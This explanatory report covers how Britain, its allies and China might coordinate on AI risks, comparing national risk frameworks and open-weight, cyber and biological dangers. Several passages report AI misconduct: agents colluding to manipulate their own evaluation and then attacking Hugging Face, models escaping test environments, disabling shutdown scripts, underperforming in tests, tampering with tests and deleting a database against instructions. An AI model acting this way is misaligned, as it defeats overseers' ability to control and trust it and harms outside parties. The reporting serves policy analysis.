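# Coordination between Britain, its Western allies and China on global AI risks, and what happens if it fails

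## Who would have to coordinate, and on what?

Coordination on global AI risks means agreement between governments on how to prevent, detect and handle cross-border dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. Serious diplomacy on the subject began in November 2023, when Britain hosted the United States, China and about two dozen other countries at Bletchley Park. Governments have since discussed it at the United Nations, at the G20 and in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents.

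Most of the discussion concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as writing software, summarising research or running a long task on a computer, whereas a specialised program might only read X-rays. The boundary moves as models improve, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a study by mainly Chinese institutions with a co-lead from Cambridge, does not define the term by a fixed model size or amount of training compute. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

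### The companies and the governments

American companies lead in AI, with Chinese companies close behind. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring publicly available model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the San Francisco company Anthropic, whose main American rivals are OpenAI and Google. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The comparison excludes unreleased models, so the real American lead may be longer.

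The two countries also distribute AI differently. Most leading American models are closed, so customers send requests to the company's computers and never receive the model itself. Chinese firms mostly publish open-weight models, which means anyone can download, run and alter the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. The maker cannot withdraw such a model after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, adds that users can remove its safeguards more easily and that misuse is harder to trace, though researchers and smaller firms benefit considerably from the openness.

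Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model. According to Krywko's *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (2026), the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own computers. That matters in China, where US-led restrictions prevent companies from buying the most advanced chips. American models tend to be closed and Chinese models open, but not always. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has called for more American open models to counter China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Open models can also perform well. In a ranking of 1 September 2026 that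 appears in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four open.

Britain has no company of its own at this level. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but its parent company is American. The British government does control the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. By December 2025 the institute had enough material from more than 30 frontier systems to publish its first report on trends. Britain can also convene other governments, as it did at the Bletchley summit. It will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that year.

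Britain is what diplomats call a middle power, a country that has diplomatic or technical weight but does not lead frontier AI development. Canada and Japan are others. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep some real choice over the technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help organise them.

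"Western allies" covers the European Union and its members, as well as Canada, Japan, Australia and other countries, such as South Korea, that cooperate closely with the United States. "Western" refers here to alliances rather than geography. The United States is also Britain's ally, but it needs separate treatment because its companies build most of the models in question.

These allies do not vote as a bloc. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 58 countries, including France, India and China, endorsed a joint statement on AI. Britain and the United States did not, objecting that it lacked "operational clarity" and dealt too lightly with national security, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*. The allies line up differently on supply chains, where Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the materials and chips behind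 AI, which France at first opposed. In November 2026 Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* described further friction.

Some of this comes from a wish to depend less on American technology. Tech Policy Press' *G7 summit set to kick off amidst allies widening rift* lists France, Canada and South Korea among the countries trying to do so. Canada's approach has been to build its own computing capacity, pass narrow laws instead of one comprehensive act, and join coalitions issue by issue, as its ambassador to the UN explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

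China's government sets rules for its AI companies, including rules on chatbots that imitate people and on labelling AI-generated content. The research bodies around it, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, work with foreign scientists more freely than ministries do.

### Three kinds of danger

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Since April 2025, for example, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which fraudsters use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and try to gain access to people's accounts, secrets or money. Misuse also includes much graver possibilities, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon.

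Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a small-scale example from July 2025, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to pause changes. The firm that ran the agent quickly added safeguards, and the loss of control was brief. The worry is that a system people cannot switch off might behave the same way.

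It is uncertain how near loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for it. That judgment is less reassuring now, because the World Internet Conference cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, in July and August 2026, that models under test had reached and affected real computer systems outside the test. OpenAI's model got round its controls, whereas in Anthropic's case a faulty set-up had left outside systems accessible. Many people who fear loss of control think it would come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

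Systemic failure can happen without criminals misusing AI or an AI system disobeying instructions. Banks in many countries rely on the same few suppliers of AI chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models. If one supplier breaks down, all its customers may be in trouble at once. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in 2025 that those customers would have few alternatives.

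These dangers can also be catastrophic, systemic or both. Catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event or chain of events causing mass death or lasting damage to whole societies. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through systems many countries share, such as finance, networks or supply chains. An outage that stopped card payments in ten countries for an afternoon would be systemic but not catastrophic. An engineered pathogen could be catastrophic without being systemic if it killed millions but left banks and power stations working. A failure that spread through electricity grids and lasted most of a winter would be both.

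Official texts do not keep to these meanings. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which is closer to what most people would call catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread adoption, including slow ones such as job losses. Two delegations could therefore agree to "reduce systemic risk" and mean different things.

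### Four levels of coordination

Governments can coordinate on any of these dangers more or less closely, and four levels are worth keeping apart.

Talking is the weakest form of coordination. Officials compare their concerns and promise little beyond another meeting. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is an example. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House text that gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

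Sharing information requires more of a government, because it has to disclose something it could have kept quiet, such as an alarming test result or an accident. One way to share it is through an incident channel, an agreed line for quickly warning another government of a serious AI incident. At the same summit, Washington and Beijing agreed to create one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would warrant its use or what each side would have to tell the other. Many governments would also struggle to supply the information. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

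Common standards let governments test for the same dangers in the same way, so that officials in Tokyo or Beijing can interpret a result from London. Testing bodies from several countries have formed a network for this purpose. They have run joint tests of AI agents, and in February 2026 they published their points of agreement on automated testing. A shared standard makes a bad result hard to dismiss as a product of someone else's method, though it doesn't oblige anyone to act on that result.

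Binding limits are the strongest form of coordination. A government accepts a legal duty not to do something, or not to let its companies do it, such as training a model above a set amount of compute before it has passed certain tests. A country that honours such a limit may fall behind a rival that secretly ignores it, so these agreements depend on verification, which means checking that the other parties comply. The EU already imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models in its own market, but no comparable limit binds both the United States and China.

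The levels are ordered by how much each requires of a government, but governments don't have to go through them in sequence. A treaty might bind its members to report accidents and require nothing else of them.

### Why rivals might agree

Governments that distrust each other often make agreements, because an agreement can rest on interest instead of trust. Each side has to prefer the joint result to what it would get alone, and has to be able either to notice cheating or to live with it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while their nuclear missiles were pointed at each other. Neither wanted a war by mistake, and neither gave up any military advantage by installing a teleprinter link for written messages. A warning about an AI system that has escaped its operators would be similar, because the sender gives up little and the receiver can compare the warning with its own evidence.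 A cap on training would require each side to give up much more and would be easier to evade, so mutual interest alone will not be enough to sustain it.

People on both sides have made this argument. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told ABC News in September 2026 that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but that it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke the same week of "a growing need" for cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and slow its progress, but also says that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

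That last combination is where the difficulty lies. China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay with a complaint about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". President Trump says that regulation would hand the lead to China. Washington also accuses Chinese firms of extracting the abilities of American models, which can be done by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Beijing replies that the Americans want a monopoly. All of this was on the record by 17 September 2026, yet about a week later the two governments announced their dialogue and incident channel. Hostility did not prevent them from agreeing at the two lowest levels, but that is weak evidence about whether they can agree at the higher ones.

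### What Washington means by "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence in the US, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. In American government documents from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" therefore probably includes systems as simple as a spam filter.

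Elsewhere, "superintelligence", usually one word, means AI far beyond human ability, and people who want to ban superintelligence use it in this sense. The US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", however, is about AI in general. Usage is not settled even in America. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same government web pages, and California has ordered its agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

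### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: 28 countries, including China, and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration in Britain.
- May 2024: AI developers make joint safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- February 2025: 58 countries endorse the Paris summit statement; Britain and the United States do not.
- February 2026: More than 100 experts publish the second International AI Safety Report, ahead of a summit in India.
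- July 2026: The UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and 29 countries found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree in Washington on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- November 2026: The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls for a Manchester Compact on AI safety.
- December 2026: G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami, with new AISI proposals on international standards promised beforehand.

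## Why would the dangers reach every country, whatever its form of government?

Much of the danger from AI would reach Britain, the United States and China alike, despite their very different political systems. Anyone in any country can copy an open-weight model. Developers everywhere train models by similar methods, which fail in similar ways. Attackers can break into software that the whole world uses, and an outbreak of disease in one country can become a pandemic. Other dangers, such as surveillance, depend much more on who governs.

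### Nobody can recall an open model

Once a company releases an open-weight model, users can copy it and strip out its safeguards. If the company later discovers that the model can do something dangerous, it can take down the original, but the copies keep working. A government that then bans the model can punish people who use it at home but can do little about users abroad. Blocking foreign AI services doesn't help much either, because attackers can still use the model against the country from abroad.

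How soon this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and Raschka's comparison is one of several estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap in general ability and, separately, in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only cyber skills.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General, best Chinese open model | 93 days |
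| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

Open models are not steadily catching up on every measure. By Raschka's count, their lag at release rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, then fell to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out in November 2026. The gap in cyber skills did narrow from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put it at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be closer to the truth because developers can tune a model to a public test.

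Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to find and exploit unknown flaws in a popular web browser. Its developer can watch what customers ask for, close suspicious accounts and give the browser's maker early access to fix the flaws. If open models are six months behind, then by July anyone can download a model with the same ability and use it without an account that could be closed. Defenders have those six months to prepare. A browser maker can do a lot in that time, but a hospital may not manage to replace its ten-year-old equipment. Open models are also much cheaper to run, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out, so more people can afford to attack.

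Some open models hardly need altering first. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. This is true of abilities that open models already have, but developers can still restrict the newest ones for a few months.

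The same freedom to copy also benefits countries that have no leading AI company. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have left the strongest open models available because they are Chinese.

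### Training fails for technical reasons

Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A program adjusts the model's weights until its outputs score well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. A coding agent that earns a high score whenever its software passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing good software. Alignment is the work of making models do what their developers intend. A laboratory in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco may want different things from a model, but both have to turn what they want into a score, and either can end up with a model that has learned something else.

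On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors warned Britain's prime minister that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed this but "remain highly uncertain", in the words that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee the next day. They also wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

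Much of their evidence is about how AI companies use AI to build the next models. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that goes through the letter, gives the figures. OpenAI told the institute that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of these several-hour research tasks without human help. At Anthropic, AI leads 26% of research and development while people only supervise, up from under 1% in February. De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

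The companies supplied these figures about themselves, and they have reasons to want their progress to look fast. METR, an independent testing organisation, found that the pace of AI research progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. But *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) cautions that Anthropic did not let METR publish some of the important data and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. AISI's *Technical primer* says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. If it does speed up, each generation of AI will shape more of the next one, and developers may not have time to test safeguards before they need them.

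The letter also covers how hard it is to supervise so many agents. About 30,000 work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags suspicious records of their work, but people read only about one in 2,000 of the flagged records, according to ai-monitor. A model that behaves well in a test might also behave differently in real use. The institute found that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, usually recognised when it was being tested, even though the testers had tried to disguise this. When the testers used the same model to check another model's conduct, it missed some of the violations they already knew about.

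One failure at OpenAI had already done harm outside the company. In July 2026 about 1,200 of its agents, which should have been isolated from one another, worked together for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share open models. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

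Politics still affects how well a country copes with such failures, because it can determine whether an employee dares to report a fault and whether officials can demand to see an unreleased model. But it does not remove the technical problem, and official Chinese risk documents also list loss of control as a risk. Outsiders know less about how often Chinese laboratories have similar accidents, because the detailed evidence comes from American companies.

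Opinions differ widely on how bad the result could be. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI will threaten humanity's survival within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This is one expert's judgement, and there are no past cases from which to calculate such a number.

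### The whole world uses the same software

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry, which did not involve AI, locked computers in about 150 countries within days. It hit hospitals in Britain, the interior ministry in Russia and universities in China because they all ran versions of Windows with the same flaw. It spread so widely because governments that disagree on most things still buy the same operating systems and build on the same free software libraries.

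AI makes attacks of this kind easier to prepare. Serious attacks used to depend on a small number of highly skilled criminals. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* (April 2026) warned that new models could find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them. These abilities are also improving faster. AISI had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026).

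In December 2026 AISI published its strongest test result so far, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built, with strengthened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

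Conditions in the test favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The result shows that an attack costing less than many plane tickets can defeat a network with no security staff on duty, but not that the models could defeat a bank that has them. If open models stay six or seven months behind on cyber skills, anyone may be able to download a model this capable around the middle of 2027.

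Open models can already exploit delays in software repairs. When the makers of an open-source program fix a flaw, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can read the correction, work out what the flaw was and use it against people who still have the old version. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open model, had built such attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Firefox is free, and people use it under every kind of government.

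Models have also entered real systems by accident. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which programmers anywhere can download code. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

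Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). No one disputes that these models entered real companies' systems. How much the models understood about what they were doing is open to interpretation, and the faulty set-up in Anthropic's cases was a human error. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treat the incidents as a pattern, writing in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards".

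The evidence is weaker for the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. It is established that a cyber attack forced some of the department's services offline in late November 2026. Burnham then told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers. His statement should be taken seriously because he has access to intelligence, but it leaves open whether AI carried out most of the attack or only helped to write a convincing email. Woollacott's description of the attack as "AI-fuelled" goes further than Burnham's statement.

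Burnham also said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Woollacott specifies that these were attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, so part of the rise could come from victims becoming better at recognising AI's involvement or more willing to report it. The agency has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times.

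### Disease crosses borders

A person who wants to cause an outbreak needs knowledge, materials and practical laboratory skill. AI helps most with the knowledge. In 2024, AISI's tests showed models performing at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, according to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Answering exam questions is much easier than growing a pathogen, so that result alone does not show a novice could make a weapon.

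Several developers nonetheless added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also found it hard to judge how much AI raises the real danger, since would-be attackers still have to obtain materials and make a procedure work. Safeguards on closed models also lose much of their value once an open model can do the same job. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, which is a reason for concern here, though a model can accept a task and still do it badly.

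If an attack succeeded, borders would give little protection. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. By 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic, 114 countries had reported cases. A government could forbid every dangerous experiment at home and still face an outbreak that began elsewhere.

Of the four routes, biology has the least evidence of actual AI-related harm but possibly the worst outcome. AI-related cyber attacks have already happened, but they have been limited so far. An attacker in a laboratory faces obstacles that a hacker does not, so the growing number of hacking cases is not evidence that a biological attack is close.

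### Some dangers depend on who governs

Surveillance is the clearest exception. AI lets a state search millions of hours of video or read everyone's messages, which used to take huge numbers of officials. Whether the state does so depends on its laws and on whether a court can stop it. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing child. In a country without independent courts, a person under surveillance has far less chance of challenging it. Democracies are at risk too, because a government can change the law or ignore it.

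Governments also disagree about censorship, which the Chinese government considers part of keeping AI safe and most Western governments consider one of AI's harms. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese companies train their models to avoid certain political subjects. China and Western governments could therefore agree on a common standard for "safe" models only if it left out political content.

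Election interference matters most where elections decide who governs. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A one-party state has less to fear from such calls, though its leaders may well fear AI-made rumours that bring crowds onto the streets.

AI could also concentrate power in democracies as well as autocracies. The British government warned in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". In an autocracy those few would probably be the rulers, who could rely less on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. In a democracy they might be the heads of a few companies. A democracy has more ways to resist, through courts, a free press and elections, but these work only if people use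 them before the power has shifted.

### Some countries are more exposed than others

A danger that can reach every country will not hit them all equally hard. A country that pays its pensions and runs its hospitals through computer networks has more to lose from a cyber attack than one that still uses paper, but it usually has more security specialists too. Middle-income countries that have put their public services online quickly and cannot afford to keep the software up to date may be in the worst position.

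Access to the newest models matters too, because defenders can use them to find flaws before attackers do. This gives the United States an advantage over its allies as well as over China. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AISI. If even Britain, with one of the world's leading testing bodies, cannot be sure of getting access to a new model, smaller countries have little chance. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government first when they found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in late 2026.

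Form of government is a poor guide to how well a country will respond to an emergency. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for their readiness for an epidemic. Both then had more Covid-19 deaths per head in 2020 than most other rich countries. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the new disease, and reprimands of this kind delay an alarm. Yet the Chinese government used strict lockdowns to keep the country's reported death rate far below the American and British ones for almost three years. An AI emergency would require both early warning, which a free press helps to provide, and quick action, which a powerful state can take.

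Open models, failures of training, attacks on shared software and engineered disease can therefore harm a country "regardless of governance system". The dangers of surveillance and censorship do depend on the system of government, and those of election interference and the concentration of power partly do. How much damage a country suffers depends more on its money, its preparation and its access to the best models. Because an AI-assisted pandemic could harm both Britain and China, they have a common interest in preventing one, even if they never agree on what a chatbot may say about politics.

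## Do London, Washington, Brussels and Beijing worry about the same risks?

All four governments name biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks among the dangers of AI. China, the EU and Britain also name loss of control, which the main American plan treats as a research problem. The four governments differ most over information. China's government requires models to avoid certain political subjects, and the American government counts that censorship as a reason to distrust Chinese models.

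### What each government has put in writing

China's main list of AI risks is in a framework written by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. Version 1.0 already mentioned weapons knowledge and job losses, but it raised loss of control only as an extreme case in which AI became self-aware, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

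Version 2.0 was more practical. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that it proposed keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, because terrorists might otherwise get the knowledge from a model. It suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" as emergency measures against loss of control. It also warned of a steep fall in demand for traditional labour, and of criminals using open models to train malicious ones. For open models, it proposed little more than assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to the next.

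By September 2026 TC260 was describing loss of control as something that had begun to happen on a small scale. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box about models that disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no companies, but the break-ins resemble those that American developers disclosed that summer. In the preface, TC260 also raises recursive self-improvement as a concern and asks whether the speed and direction of the technology could go beyond what people can foresee and control.

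President Xi has publicly backed this concern. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 repeated the list almost word for word in version 3.0. Officials who work on loss of control can now cite the president, though the repeated wording doesn't show how much money or authority will follow.

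The framework is not compulsory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, as China had already done for labelling AI-generated content. Chinese law is still general on the more serious risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks without saying which ones. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

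China wrote its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 for a foreign audience. The plan calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", but most of its 13 points are about other things, such as computing power, data and help for developing countries.

The American list is shorter. *America's AI Action Plan*, also from July 2025, warns that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyber attacks and develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It gives much of the testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The plan also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. It does not mention recursive self-improvement.

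Later executive action has mostly aimed to prevent regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

Only the EU has turned its list into binding law for the most capable models. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show compliance. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. The code lists self-improvement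 as one possible cause of loss of control. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must make a first report within two days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

Britain's list of risks is the research agenda of AISI, its testing body. The May 2025 agenda covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, crimes such as fraud, AI systems that act on their own, and AI's influence on what people believe. The directors' letter to Burnham in November 2026 showed that recursive self-improvement had since moved to the top. AISI relies on developers to let it test their models, whereas the European Commission can demand information and impose fines.

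The table covers versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Chinese framework, the American action plan, the EU's Act and code, and AISI's agenda and letter.

| Risk | China | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | As a research topic | Yes | Yes |
| Self-improvement | Yes | No | As a cause of loss of control | Yes |
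| Information control | Wants to block "illegal information" | Objects to Chinese censorship | Wants to prevent mass manipulation | Studies AI persuasion |
| Jobs | Yes | Yes, mainly retraining | Not as a systemic risk | Not a main priority |

Agreement seems most likely on the risks in the top three rows. Sun Chenghao, who studies US-China relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, names almost the same three as shared risks in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026): AI-assisted cyber attacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents.

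However, governments can list the same risks and still prioritise them differently. Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing is more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue AI. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" in version 3.0. The White House would say much the same of its own plan, so the two governments that matter most for frontier AI both put development first.

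They also disagree about what counts as a danger. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, accusing "individual countries" of maliciously cutting off chips and software. The American plan recommends enforcing those controls more strictly, as a security measure. Washington could therefore read a promise to "reduce AI risks" as a reason to keep its chip restrictions, while Beijing could read it as a commitment to lift them.

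### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" means protection from enemies. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* sometimes uses the two English words together, as in "safety and security risks". The title page of version 3.0 translates *anquan* as "safety" in the framework's name and as the "security" in "cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

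*Anquan* also covers the security of the state, so the difficulty goes beyond translation. China's National Security Law of 2015 makes "political security" the foundation of national security, and political security means above all keeping the Communist Party in power. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that version 2.0 is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A Western safety researcher would recognise humanity's long-term survival as the subject of the field, but might not expect to see it listed with social stability.

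The most exact rules on *anquan* govern what chatbots may say. TC260's 2024 technical requirements for public chatbots list 31 risks for developers to test for, starting with content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked in a test. It must also answer at least 95% of a second set, so that it cannot pass by refusing everything. The framework's warnings about weapons knowledge have no comparable pass mark. Sheehan and Singer likewise found that control over politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and did not expect that to change.

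"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It suggests two senses: a system stops following its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. The EU's code is close to the second, describing people as no longer able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For the Chinese leadership, it also matters which people are in control. Sheehan and Singer describe a fear that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". This could make cooperation easier, because a party so concerned with control has its own reasons not to want machines that nobody can switch off.

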